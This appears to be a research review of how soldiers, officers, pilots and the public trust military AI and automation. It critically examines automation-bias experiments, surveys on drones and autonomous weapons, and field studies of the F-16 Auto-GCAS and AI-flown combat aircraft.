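In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared how people respond to machine and human advice, using a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

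The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, since beginners in many subjects are overconfident. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. After adjusting for other differences, the chance of switching after advice from the algorithm was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those at the top.

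This pattern fits the theory, but switching is not the same as automation bias, because a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so most of them had good reason to take advice. The top of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 people answered both quiz questions on AI fully correctly. A separate analysis of accuracy supports the theory better. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used the algorithm's advice more accurately, and their accuracy rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as that background increased.

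People who trusted AI more than average were considerably more likely to follow an algorithm that had been extensively tested than one that had not. For people with less trust, the description of the testing mattered less than their general opinion of AI. An armed force that publishes good test results may therefore persuade mainly people already inclined to use the system.

### Cadets compared with the public

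In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer:

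| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all these rounds. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so the chance of following wrong advice was roughly twice these percentages. In a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimated chance was 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

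Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes the use of AI, may explain the gap, but accept that they cannot prove it. Differences in skill and timing could also explain it. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. A statistical adjustment may not fully account for such a large difference. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but such knowledge may still affect how people treat advice from an "AI algorithm".

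They also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but the counts cast doubt on this. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four in nine chance of advice from the algorithm, the expected total is about 524 rounds, close to the 516 in the table. The table therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm merely agreed with the cadet. Not switching counts as rejection, so a cadet who was right from the start and received correct advice would apparently count as having rejected it. If so, much of the 44 percent is agreement, and the experiment is a poor measure of how often cadets turned down help they needed.

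Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser, human or machine, had been through extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when testing was unfinished. The matched public sample switched in 11.7 and 11.4 percent of rounds, respectively. An armed force would want its officers to pay attention to test results, provided that the descriptions they receive are honest. In this experiment, however, the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the one whose testing was unfinished.

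### Three months with a robot

A single session cannot show what happens as people get to know a machine. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer experiment, in which 62 US military cadets spent three months of a course in a simulated command centre. A robot with a humanlike face helped 41 of them with intelligence and targets, and a person did the same job for the other 21.

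Afterwards the cadets faced a hypothetical war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die. Sacrificing all the civilians would kill 4 million people and sacrificing all the soldiers would kill 6 million, and cadets could also choose compromises in between. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead. Cadets recorded a choice before any advice and after each recommendation.

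After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with the human adviser. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation. The two groups' initial rates of change are similar, but with groups this small, the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice simply because the researchers asked again.

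The cadets' written comments about the robot were often much less favourable than the overall figures would suggest. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others considered it useful for intelligence but not for advice. Very few in either group said that they were just following the adviser, and those who changed their minds mostly cited the number of lives saved. The adviser may have influenced them by drawing attention to one consideration, which they then treated as their own reason. A questionnaire about trust would miss that kind of influence. Some of the sceptics were among the cadets who refused to change their minds, so their comments were consistent with their decisions.

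### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

The US Department of Defense set up a centre in 2023 to develop better measures. The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, known as CaTE, involves the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and works with all the armed services. An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on the part that concerns weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how it collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events:

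| Event | Soldiers |
|---|---|
| Tabletop war game with present and future robots | 13 |
| Demonstration of four drone systems | 10 |
| Virtual battlefield with an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot | 26 |
| Three weeks of mock combat | 18 |
| Exercise linking new sensors, weapons and vehicles | 23 |
| Live firing with a drone and a four-legged robot | 24 |

The researchers gave soldiers questionnaires before and after they trained with the machines. They also put recorders and body cameras on operators, followed units through exercises, and based the virtual battlefield on the terrain and mistakes of earlier events. Together, these methods could show where soldiers' actions differ from their answers, for example when a soldier rates a drone highly but still sends someone to check what it found.

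Existing questionnaires came mainly from civilians or from young service members with little field experience, so the laboratory wrote its own with help from experienced soldiers. It asked whether soldiers would prefer the machine or a "battle buddy" for jobs such as covering fire and guarding a flank. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, produced four groups. Three were about carrying out the mission, danger, and how the machine compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, since its questions were favourable to the machine but counted against the rest. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing questions that asked two things at once. The analysis used data from only 67 participants across three events, which is few for this method.

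The weapons also caused problems. The laboratory had divided soldiers at the live firing into three groups, each meant to see the drone perform with a different degree of success. This would have been an experiment with real equipment, but the event ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers adjusted its sights and finished a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues treat the broken drones as useful information about trust, and soldiers probably did learn something from them, but an obvious breakdown is a different problem from a wrong answer that looks right.

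In 2025 the researchers were still processing the recordings and planned to use future funding to finish interpreting them. By then CaTE's weapons research had produced a large archive and a draft questionnaire that needed more work. It had not established what makes soldiers' trust match what a weapon can do.

### Whether students can stand in for crews

Most of this research is done outside military units. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines, most of them done in laboratories and of limited relevance to real settings. Students are a reasonable choice for studying widespread habits, such as losing confidence in a machine after seeing it fail, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained crew will accept a wrong answer. West Point cadets accepted wrong answers less than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education,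 even though cadets are not yet officers or experienced operators.

Using real operators does not guarantee a useful experiment. In one study, researchers gave 22 unmanned aircraft operators a hypothetical target identification system that was either highly reliable or unreliable. The two groups did not differ in how much they trusted it. The researchers blamed their method. They may be right, or experienced operators may form an opinion of a machine more slowly than students do.

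No laboratory experiment has shown how fear affects reliance on machines, and the evidence on milder pressure is mixed. Pearson (2016) had 126 participants choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a person gave conflicting advice. Participants trusted the tool less as their workload rose and trusted the person more as the risk seemed greater. These results suggest that crews under fire would rely less on machines, but the Patriot crews of 2003 relied on theirs. The Army had trained them to do so, whereas laboratory participants usually first use the machine on the day of the experiment.

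The experiments also differ from real use in how often the machine is wrong. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. This difference is hard to remove because researchers need many errors to study, and if an aid failed once in 1,000 cases, about nine in ten people who used it for 100 cases would see no mistakes. Yet a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Laboratory rates may therefore understate how often crews will miss the rare mistakes of a machine that has worked well for months.

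## Surveys of soldiers, officers and the public

Researchers can use surveys to reach many soldiers and officers who never take part in laboratory experiments, and to ask about weapons that nobody has built yet. But the answers are opinions about imagined machines, and people may act differently when they have to use a real one. One military survey on trust in drones started a public argument about whether such opinions predict behaviour.

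### Air-strike controllers and drones

In 2014 and early 2015 the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who direct or help direct air strikes from the ground. *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (Schneider and Macdonald 2016) reports about 500 surveys and interviews, while *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider 2018) reports about 450. Respondents chose between a crewed aircraft and a drone in scenarios that varied the risk to the aircrew, the troops on the ground, the mission and civilians.

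*Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) quotes an article by the two researchers, which reports that 63 percent of respondents preferred the crewed aircraft when aircrew and ground troops both faced a high risk. Almost 90 percent preferred it when the enemy was near and friendly fire was a serious danger. Interviewers also asked controllers to imagine a remotely piloted version of the A-10, a slow, heavily armed jet designed to support ground troops. The controllers would rather have had one A-10 with a pilot on board than ten without.

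Controllers told Schneider and Macdonald that they wanted a "warm fuzzy", meaning a pilot who had "skin in the game" because they were flying low enough to be in danger. They also doubted drones because a drone's pilot sees sharp video of a small area, as if through a "soda straw", and may miss what surrounds it. The think tank CNAS (2018) replied that better drones could solve many of these problems.

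Macdonald and Schneider define confidence as the belief that a drone can do the job and trust as the willingness to use it. Lee and See would call the first a belief and the second an intention. The survey didn't measure either very directly, because it asked which of two aircraft people preferred. A controller could believe that a drone can do the job, and be willing to use one, but still choose the A-10.

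The researchers expected controllers who knew drones better to favour them more. On average, drones made up 20 percent of the aircraft a respondent had directed. Controllers with a higher percentage preferred drones slightly more often, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.31). Controllers who had more contact than average with drone crews were about twice as likely as the others to prefer drones, and also about twice as likely to have no preference. That difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.11). The survey may have had too few experienced respondents to show whether familiarity affects preference.

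Senior pilots of the Predator and Reaper, the main American armed drones, were among those who objected to the whole survey in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). They complained that some respondents were observers who are not qualified to direct a strike, and that about half of the Marine Corps's controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft. The survey's researchers had also used a "snowball" sample, in which respondents recommend others, and this can end up recording the views of a circle of friends.

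Both groups of critics pointed out that people fly these drones. A controller talks to a Reaper's pilot by radio, just as with a fighter pilot. The survey is therefore mostly evidence of how troops felt about remote pilots, and weaker evidence of how they would feel about aircraft that choose their own actions. Controllers might like an autonomous aircraft even less, because it has no pilot to share the danger, but the survey did not ask them about this.

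Anderson and colleagues also compared the survey answers with what controllers did. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk. Some were within 25 metres of those troops. During the campaign against Islamic State, strikes by drones and by crewed aircraft increased together, even as more fighter aircraft became available.

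This record is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of drones under fire, but it does not refute the survey. The 70 percent is the share of Reaper strikes that were close to friendly troops. Testing the survey's result would require knowing how often controllers who could have had either aircraft chose a Reaper for a close strike. Reapers also carry a missile small enough to use where a fighter's bomb would kill friendly troops too, so a controller might choose a Reaper and still wish it had a pilot on board. The drone crews accept that the controllers in the sample preferred crewed aircraft at the time, but deny that this was still true in 2018.

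Askonas and Howard, one of whom had been a controller in Iraq, add that only one documented drone strike hit American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens by crewed aircraft. They concede that there were more crewed aircraft. The comparison doesn't show which type was safer without the number of close strikes each carried out. Macdonald and Schneider replied that they had never tried to establish whether the controllers' perceptions were accurate.

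### Australian cadets and armed robots

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asked about machines with more independence. Their survey, from early 2019, covers more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all of them aged 18 to 24. The trainees said how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots, at four levels of autonomy:

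- **A person controls every function.** Only 3.3 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.
- **The robot performs some preprogrammed functions under human control.** This figure rose to 6 percent.
- **The robot makes preprogrammed decisions about using force in a set area.** A slim majority, 51.7 percent, were still willing or somewhat willing.
- **The robot decides for itself when to use force.** Among Army trainees 48.2 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, as were 50 percent in the Air Force and 41.9 percent in the Navy.

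Galliott and Wyatt conclude that "a significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy with the fully autonomous robot, but their own figures come to about 47 percent when weighted by the size of each service. The majority presumably includes people who were uncertain. The trend is still clear, and it contradicts the common assumption that military people will welcome autonomous weapons.

The survey's wording probably affected the answers too. Galliott and Wyatt note that the milder descriptions fit equipment Australia already uses, such as remotely operated gun turrets, and doubt that the trainees would refuse to serve alongside it. Some trainees may have been reacting to the idea of a "robot" in combat.

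The survey also asked how important various benefits and risks were to the trainees' views:

| Consideration | Rated "important" |
|---|---|
| Less harm to Australian troops, allies and civilians (three separate questions) | 83–89% |
| Accuracy of targeting | 86% |
| Safety | 83% |
| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Accountability | 59.4% |
| Effect on unit cohesion | 45.4% |
| Lower costs | 26.5% |
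| Less harm to enemy combatants | Under 12% |

Defence planners often promote autonomous systems as a way to save money, but this does little to persuade the people who would serve alongside these systems. Galliott and Wyatt found the last figure worrying and recommended more ethics training. They also want trainees to practise with robots early, because soldiers are unlikely to trust a machine that their lieutenant won't work with.

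Trainees can call every item on a list like this important. Their answers therefore do not show how much accuracy they would give up for more human control, or whether they would accept a safe robot if nobody were accountable for it.

### Nine scenarios at the war colleges

In a conjoint experiment, respondents rate scenarios that combine several features. A computer sets each feature at random, so high-precision and low-precision scenarios have, on average, the same mix of other features. If the high-precision scenarios get higher ratings, the difference is due to precision, apart from chance variation.

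*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports such an experiment, conducted in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American military draws its generals and admirals. In a 2024 commentary on the same survey, Lushenko writes that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, and that they were a convenience sample that does not represent the Army, the Navy or the military as a whole.

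Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. The nine scenarios varied nine features:

- whether the technology was based on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- how far it operated without a person
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of American soldiers it saved
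- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

After each scenario the officer rated his or her trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral. The table gives the estimated effect of changing one feature while averaging over the others:

| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
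|---|---|
| Civilian casualties: from 0–2 to the highest number | −0.31 |
| Precision: from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation: from none to international | +0.09 |
| Control: from shared with a person to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Purpose: from strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: from medium to high | +0.05 |

Trust averaged 0.70 at maximum precision and 0.59 at moderate precision. This is a real but modest difference, equivalent to about 3.8 and 3.4 on the original scale. Civilian casualties affected trust nearly three times as much as precision did. Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical of AI, but every average in the article is above neutral except the 0.47 for scenarios with the most civilian casualties.

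The officers weighed civilian lives against soldiers' lives. One officer would not trust a system that caused 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if it saved at least as many Americans. Trust fell once civilian casualties exceeded about 20, however much the system contributed to the mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the view that new technology has made officers indifferent to civilians or unwilling to accept losses of their own.

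The officers trusted systems that shared control with a person (an average of 0.68) more than fully autonomous systems (0.59) or manually operated ones. The effect of autonomy depended on the system's purpose, and full autonomy reduced trust by 0.12 when the technology carried out strikes. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another wanted precision above 95 percent for any strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

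Officers' trust averaged 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives little support to Lushenko's emphasis on international regulation in particular. The officers disliked having no regulation at all. Those who favoured congressional approval of military AI also trusted it more, but that result was only marginally significant and rests on the officers' own opinions, which the experiment did not vary. Trust did not clearly differ by where the technology was based or by whether rivals such as China and Russia had also adopted it.

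A larger problem is that the ratings may not measure only trust. The scenarios told officers how many people the system had killed and how much it had helped, which a commander deciding whether to use it would not yet know. Lee and See's definition of trust requires an uncertain outcome. The large effect of civilian casualties may therefore reflect disapproval of a bad result more than distrust of the system. Precision, autonomy and regulation are better guides to trust because a commander can know about them beforehand.

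Lushenko's two accounts of the survey also differ on its subject. In the 2024 commentary, Lushenko treats it as a study of working with machines on the battlefield. Lushenko later presents it as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, and argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war. That may be true, but the scenarios describe an army using a new technology in a war that has already begun. An officer's view of a drone with 95 percent precision is weak evidence of whether he or she would accept software's advice on starting a war.

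Stated trust may also poorly predict what officers do. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that recorded people's decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The project's findings suggest that people do not always consider the information a decision-support system gives them, although researchers usually assume they will.

The ratings also do not show what officers think now. The survey took place more than two years before the war with Iran, so the respondents had not seen American forces use Maven on thousands of targets or read about the school in Minab. These events might have made them trust such software more because of its speed, or less because of what it missed.

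### Cadets and officers in other countries

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the same survey to nearly 500 American cadets in university officer training. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a great deal to the mission. The commentary attributes this to a difference between generations, but the cadets also had far less military experience. They may come to share the senior officers' views after serving for 20 years.

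Evidence from outside the United States is harder to compare. Lushenko suggests that the American results may hold in Britain, citing work by Miron and colleagues (2025) with senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. But that study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, is weak support for a claim about AI. Human augmentation means improving soldiers' own bodies and minds, and officers could easily welcome it while distrusting a separate machine, or the reverse.

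Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers taking Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. The response rate was 69 percent, which is good for a survey of this kind, and most respondents had 10 to 15 years of service. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved in decisions.

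When asked whether they could rely directly on a picture of the battlefield put together by an AI system, many respondents said yes, if the system had proved reliable in tests and they could understand how it worked. When asked whether AI could run a limited operation by itself and give orders to soldiers, many objected that a human must remain responsible for lethal force. A few saw less of a problem if there was practically only one order to give, and some would let AI command other machines but not people.

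Opinion in the Finnish survey seems to have shifted over time, though this may be partly because different people take the course each year. In autumn 2025, most respondents who wrote an answer to a question about restricting AI to routine tasks said that the armed forces should use it as widely as possible, because restrictions would give the enemy an advantage. The American officers' trust did not depend on which other countries had the technology. These findings are compatible, since someone can want a weapon because the enemy has it without trusting it more.

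All these officers serve the United States or countries that cooperate closely with it. None of the surveys sampled officers from China's armed forces, whose training and political supervision are very different, so the results do not show what Chinese commanders think of their own systems.

### Public opinion

Public poll results depend heavily on how the question presents the weapons. In a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz, 48 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons when the question gave no context. According to Galliott and Wyatt, opposition fell to 27 percent when people read that the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than remotely operated ones. Krause reports that opposition fell by nearly 20 percentage points when people were told that other countries were developing such weapons, and by 10 points when they were told that the weapons were a military necessity.

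Organisations that want a ban have asked the question without this context. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned a poll of 18,795 people in 2019, and 61 percent opposed autonomous weapons. Of the 1,000 Australians polled, 59 percent were opposed, 16 percent were in favour and 25 percent did not know. Pollsters then asked only the opponents for their reasons, so the results don't show why anyone supported the weapons.

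The Ipsos poll of 2021, in which 56 percent of Britons opposed autonomous weapons, found slightly less opposition than earlier polls. The most common objections were moral, followed by the lack of accountability and the risk of technical failure. People did not seem to object to the military itself, since 74 percent of respondents in a 2019 survey that Krause cites were confident that the British armed forces act in the public interest.

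Asking about killer robots also leaves out most of what armed forces do with AI. *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports on four focus groups that discussed a wider range of uses, from autonomous drones to logistics. A sample this small cannot show how common an opinion is, but focus groups let people explain what they accept and why.

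A government that wants to know whether voters would accept a particular system should ask them about that system, and ask again after it has been in the news. The Ipsos poll appeared a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and five years before the war with Iran. Many of its respondents probably knew autonomous weapons mainly from films.

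## Field studies of pilots and crews using working systems

Unlike most people surveyed about military AI, F-16 pilots in the US Air Force have used the system they were asked about. In September 2014 the Air Force began fitting their jets with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, pulls the jet up and gives control back. Researchers surveyed and interviewed these pilots over three years, long enough to see opinions change.

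### A machine that takes the controls

A pilot can fly an undamaged jet into the ground after losing track of which way is up or passing out in a hard turn. Such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Earlier safety systems mostly gave a warning. This was not enough, according to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, because the systems were prone to false alarms, pilots sometimes misread a warning or pulled up incorrectly, and an unconscious pilot could not respond.

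The designers of Auto-GCAS gave it control of the aircraft and ranked three rules for its behaviour. In order, it must do no harm to the pilot or the jet, not interfere with the mission, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and they probably would if it kept taking control during low flying. For example, if a sensitive version could prevent 98 percent of crashes but annoyed 30 percent of pilots into switching it off, it would prevent only about 69 percent of crashes overall. If a version that waited longer could prevent 90 percent, and 98 percent of pilots left it on, it would prevent about 88 percent.

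To find out how long the system could wait, pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they felt they had to. They rated their anxiety afterward, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The team measured the results in time, whereas earlier designs had used height above the ground. Height is a poor guide because a jet can fly level safely at 500 feet, but in a 45-degree dive at 500 knots it loses nearly 600 feet every second.

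The team was looking for what it called the "nuisance budget", the time between the moment a pilot would no longer object to the system pulling up and the last moment when the jet's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. If pilots normally pull up with 1.5 seconds to spare, for example, the system has to activate within those 1.5 seconds.

When it activates, Auto-GCAS levels the wings and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, as pilots learn to do in training. Two chevrons on the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot, move together as activation approaches, so an alert pilot can see it coming. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the system.

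Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. Lyons (2015) also mentions the testers' emotional ties to airmen who had died as a reason for their support. But test pilots had seen the system work many times, and nobody knew whether ordinary squadrons would accept it. Engineers had been developing it since at least 1983. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots.

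### Three years in the squadrons

Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises what F-16 pilots told researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and its partners between 2015 and 2018:

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
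| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high and universal |

In the first year pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and good and bad stories about it were circulating. Early errors made pilots uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. Technical information about what had gone wrong helped. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that pilots' trust developed partly because they attributed faults to the hardware. Ho and colleagues judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a "healthy skepticism". This fits the moderate ratings, since moderate trust may be about right for a new system with known faults.

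The turning point came in the second year, with a video of Auto-GCAS saving a student pilot. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes head-up display footage of one such rescue, the fourth confirmed save. By the third year, according to Lyons, the student's video was "kind of legendary". Pilots had also begun to practise with PARS, a related function that let them trigger a recovery themselves and feel the manoeuvre without nearly crashing.

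About two-thirds of pilots in the third year had still never experienced an activation, so their trust rested largely on what had happened to other people. Videos of saves leave out any crash that the system failed to prevent, which is the opposite of the bias in accident inquiries, which start from failures. Pilots could not have worked out a success rate from a handful of these videos, but they had other grounds for trust. Engineers had designed the system to prevent up to 98 percent of past crashes of this kind, and test pilots had found it reliable. The chevrons helped pilots understand how it worked, and they did not dispute its purpose. Pilots therefore had all three kinds of information that Lee and See identify as a basis for trust: performance, process and purpose.

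A new kind of nuisance activation appeared in the second year, but trust kept rising. By the third year pilots could predict the problem and do something about it, and a fix was on the way. That may be why, unlike the students at Cameron University, they did not lose trust.

Greater trust may also have changed how pilots flew. Lyons and colleagues had worried that pilots who expected Auto-GCAS to save them would fly more aggressively, and that the chevrons would help them do so by showing how close they were to the limit. Auto-GCAS's designers had assumed that pilots would fly as before. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, in which a jet dives to fire its gun at the ground. This may have made strafing safer or encouraged pilots to pull out later. Lyons reports no measurements of how low they flew. Such measurements would help to distinguish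 well-founded confidence from overtrust.

The rise in trust is also less certain than the table suggests, because 46 percent fewer pilots answered the third survey than the first. Suppose that half of the 142 pilots in the first survey trusted the system. If all 71 of them answered the third survey but only six of the others did, the proportion who trusted it would rise from 50 to 92 percent without anyone changing their mind. This is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the interviews identified particular events that won pilots over. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the videos from those of training, experience and repairs. The researchers also passed their findings to engineers, who used them to improve the system, so part of the rise was a response to those improvements.

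The Air Force ran this research and owned the system, and Lyons worked for the laboratory that helped develop it. The results are more credible because they include unflattering details, such as units flying with the system off. However, independent researchers have not had the same access to squadrons.

Auto-GCAS has since saved more people than its backers forecast. DefenceTalk reported that, before its introduction, they expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The company helped build the system and has an interest in a high count, but a save is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious.

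The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the US Navy will install it on two more types of jet. Israel's F-16s will also have it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### Measuring trust in a dogfight

Auto-GCAS flies the jet for only a few seconds, whereas Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme, aimed to have AI fly whole dogfights while the pilot attended to other things. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) describes it as a test of trust between pilots and machines. The programme is better known for an AI agent's 5–0 win over a human pilot in simulated dogfights in August 2020. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, told Nextgov's *Critical Update* (2021) that the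 real goal was to create teams of people and machines.

Researchers wanted to measure a pilot's trust during flight, when the pilot cannot stop to fill in a questionnaire. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in a two-seat L-29 jet trainer with sensors that recorded their physiological responses. *Automating Flight Control* explains that the AI generated commands and a safety pilot carried them out. DARPA was interested in where the pilot's head and eyes pointed, since a pilot who keeps checking the AI presumably trusts it less. It also considered adapting "miles per disengagement", a measure that developers of self-driving cars use for how far a car travels before a person takes over.

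The L-29 jet exposed pilots to real flight, which a desktop simulator cannot do. But a pilot who seemed relaxed may have trusted the safety pilot to ignore a dangerous command from the system, rather than trusting the system itself. The number of times a pilot disengages the system is as ambiguous a measure of trust as the number of times a pilot accepts its advice. Two pilots may take over equally often even though one stops dangerous mistakes and the other mostly interrupts good manoeuvres.

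Highland, in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, reports live flights in which researchers measured trust by combining disengagements with how often pilots cross-checked the autonomy and how hard they were working. The researchers validated these measures against conventional questionnaires but had not yet established whether the pilots' trust was appropriate, too high or too low. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, SoarTech, a company on the DARPA programme, planned to assess this by comparing its model of a pilot's trust with the AI's actual capability.

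The published results on performance are much clearer. DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools* notes that the programme's AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, over Edwards Air Force Base in California in December 2022. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. The flight showed that Kendall was willing to trust the AI with his life, but his presence on board, like that of the relatives on the first flight of the returning 737 Max, is not evidence of how the system will behave on later flights.

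Later work has tried to influence trust as well as measure it. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) tested an aid to help pilots divide their attention while they flew real combat manoeuvres with simulated autonomy. The aid increased their trust, improved their performance and reduced their workload. But an aid that only ever increases trust would be dangerous with a bad autopilot, so it also needs testing on autonomy that fails.

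### Uncrewed wingmen and surprising agents

In July 2026 DARPA and the Air Force were testing F-16s that AI agents can fly, with a person on the loop (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). The Air Force is also developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. One prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025.

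In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Major Greg Search (2026), the first Air Force pilot to operate this type of aircraft, describes its first live flight with autonomy software in control. The task was to hold a set altitude and speed inside an area on a map, which Search says would be easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and Search overrode it with a heading the team had planned in advance to avoid the risk of a mid-air collision.

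Pilots normally treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but an agent is valuable partly because it may find a solution that the pilot did not think of. Search therefore recommends a manual that teaches operators to judge each surprise on its merits. The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, since an agent trained for a rectangular patrol area might struggle with an irregular one. Simulator runs would provide estimates of the agent's reliability at each task, and the difficulty rating would rise when the operator is too busy to give commands.

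Probabilities could help, because small differences in reliability are hard to judge by intuition. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99.9 percent of turns right has a 95 percent chance of making 50 turns without an error. At 97 percent, the chance falls to about 22 percent. Search acknowledges that simulator figures are useful only if the training conditions resemble those of combat.

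The harder task is telling a clever surprise from a mistake in time to intervene. Combat crews will not have the subject matter expert that Search had on call. Pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS largely because it became predictable, whereas Search asks them to trust machines that are useful because they are not entirely predictable. The turn in Search's own example was a simple error, and a pilot who had waited to see whether it was a good idea might have caused a collision. For tasks such as staying inside a boundary, operators would do better to keep treating surprises as faults.

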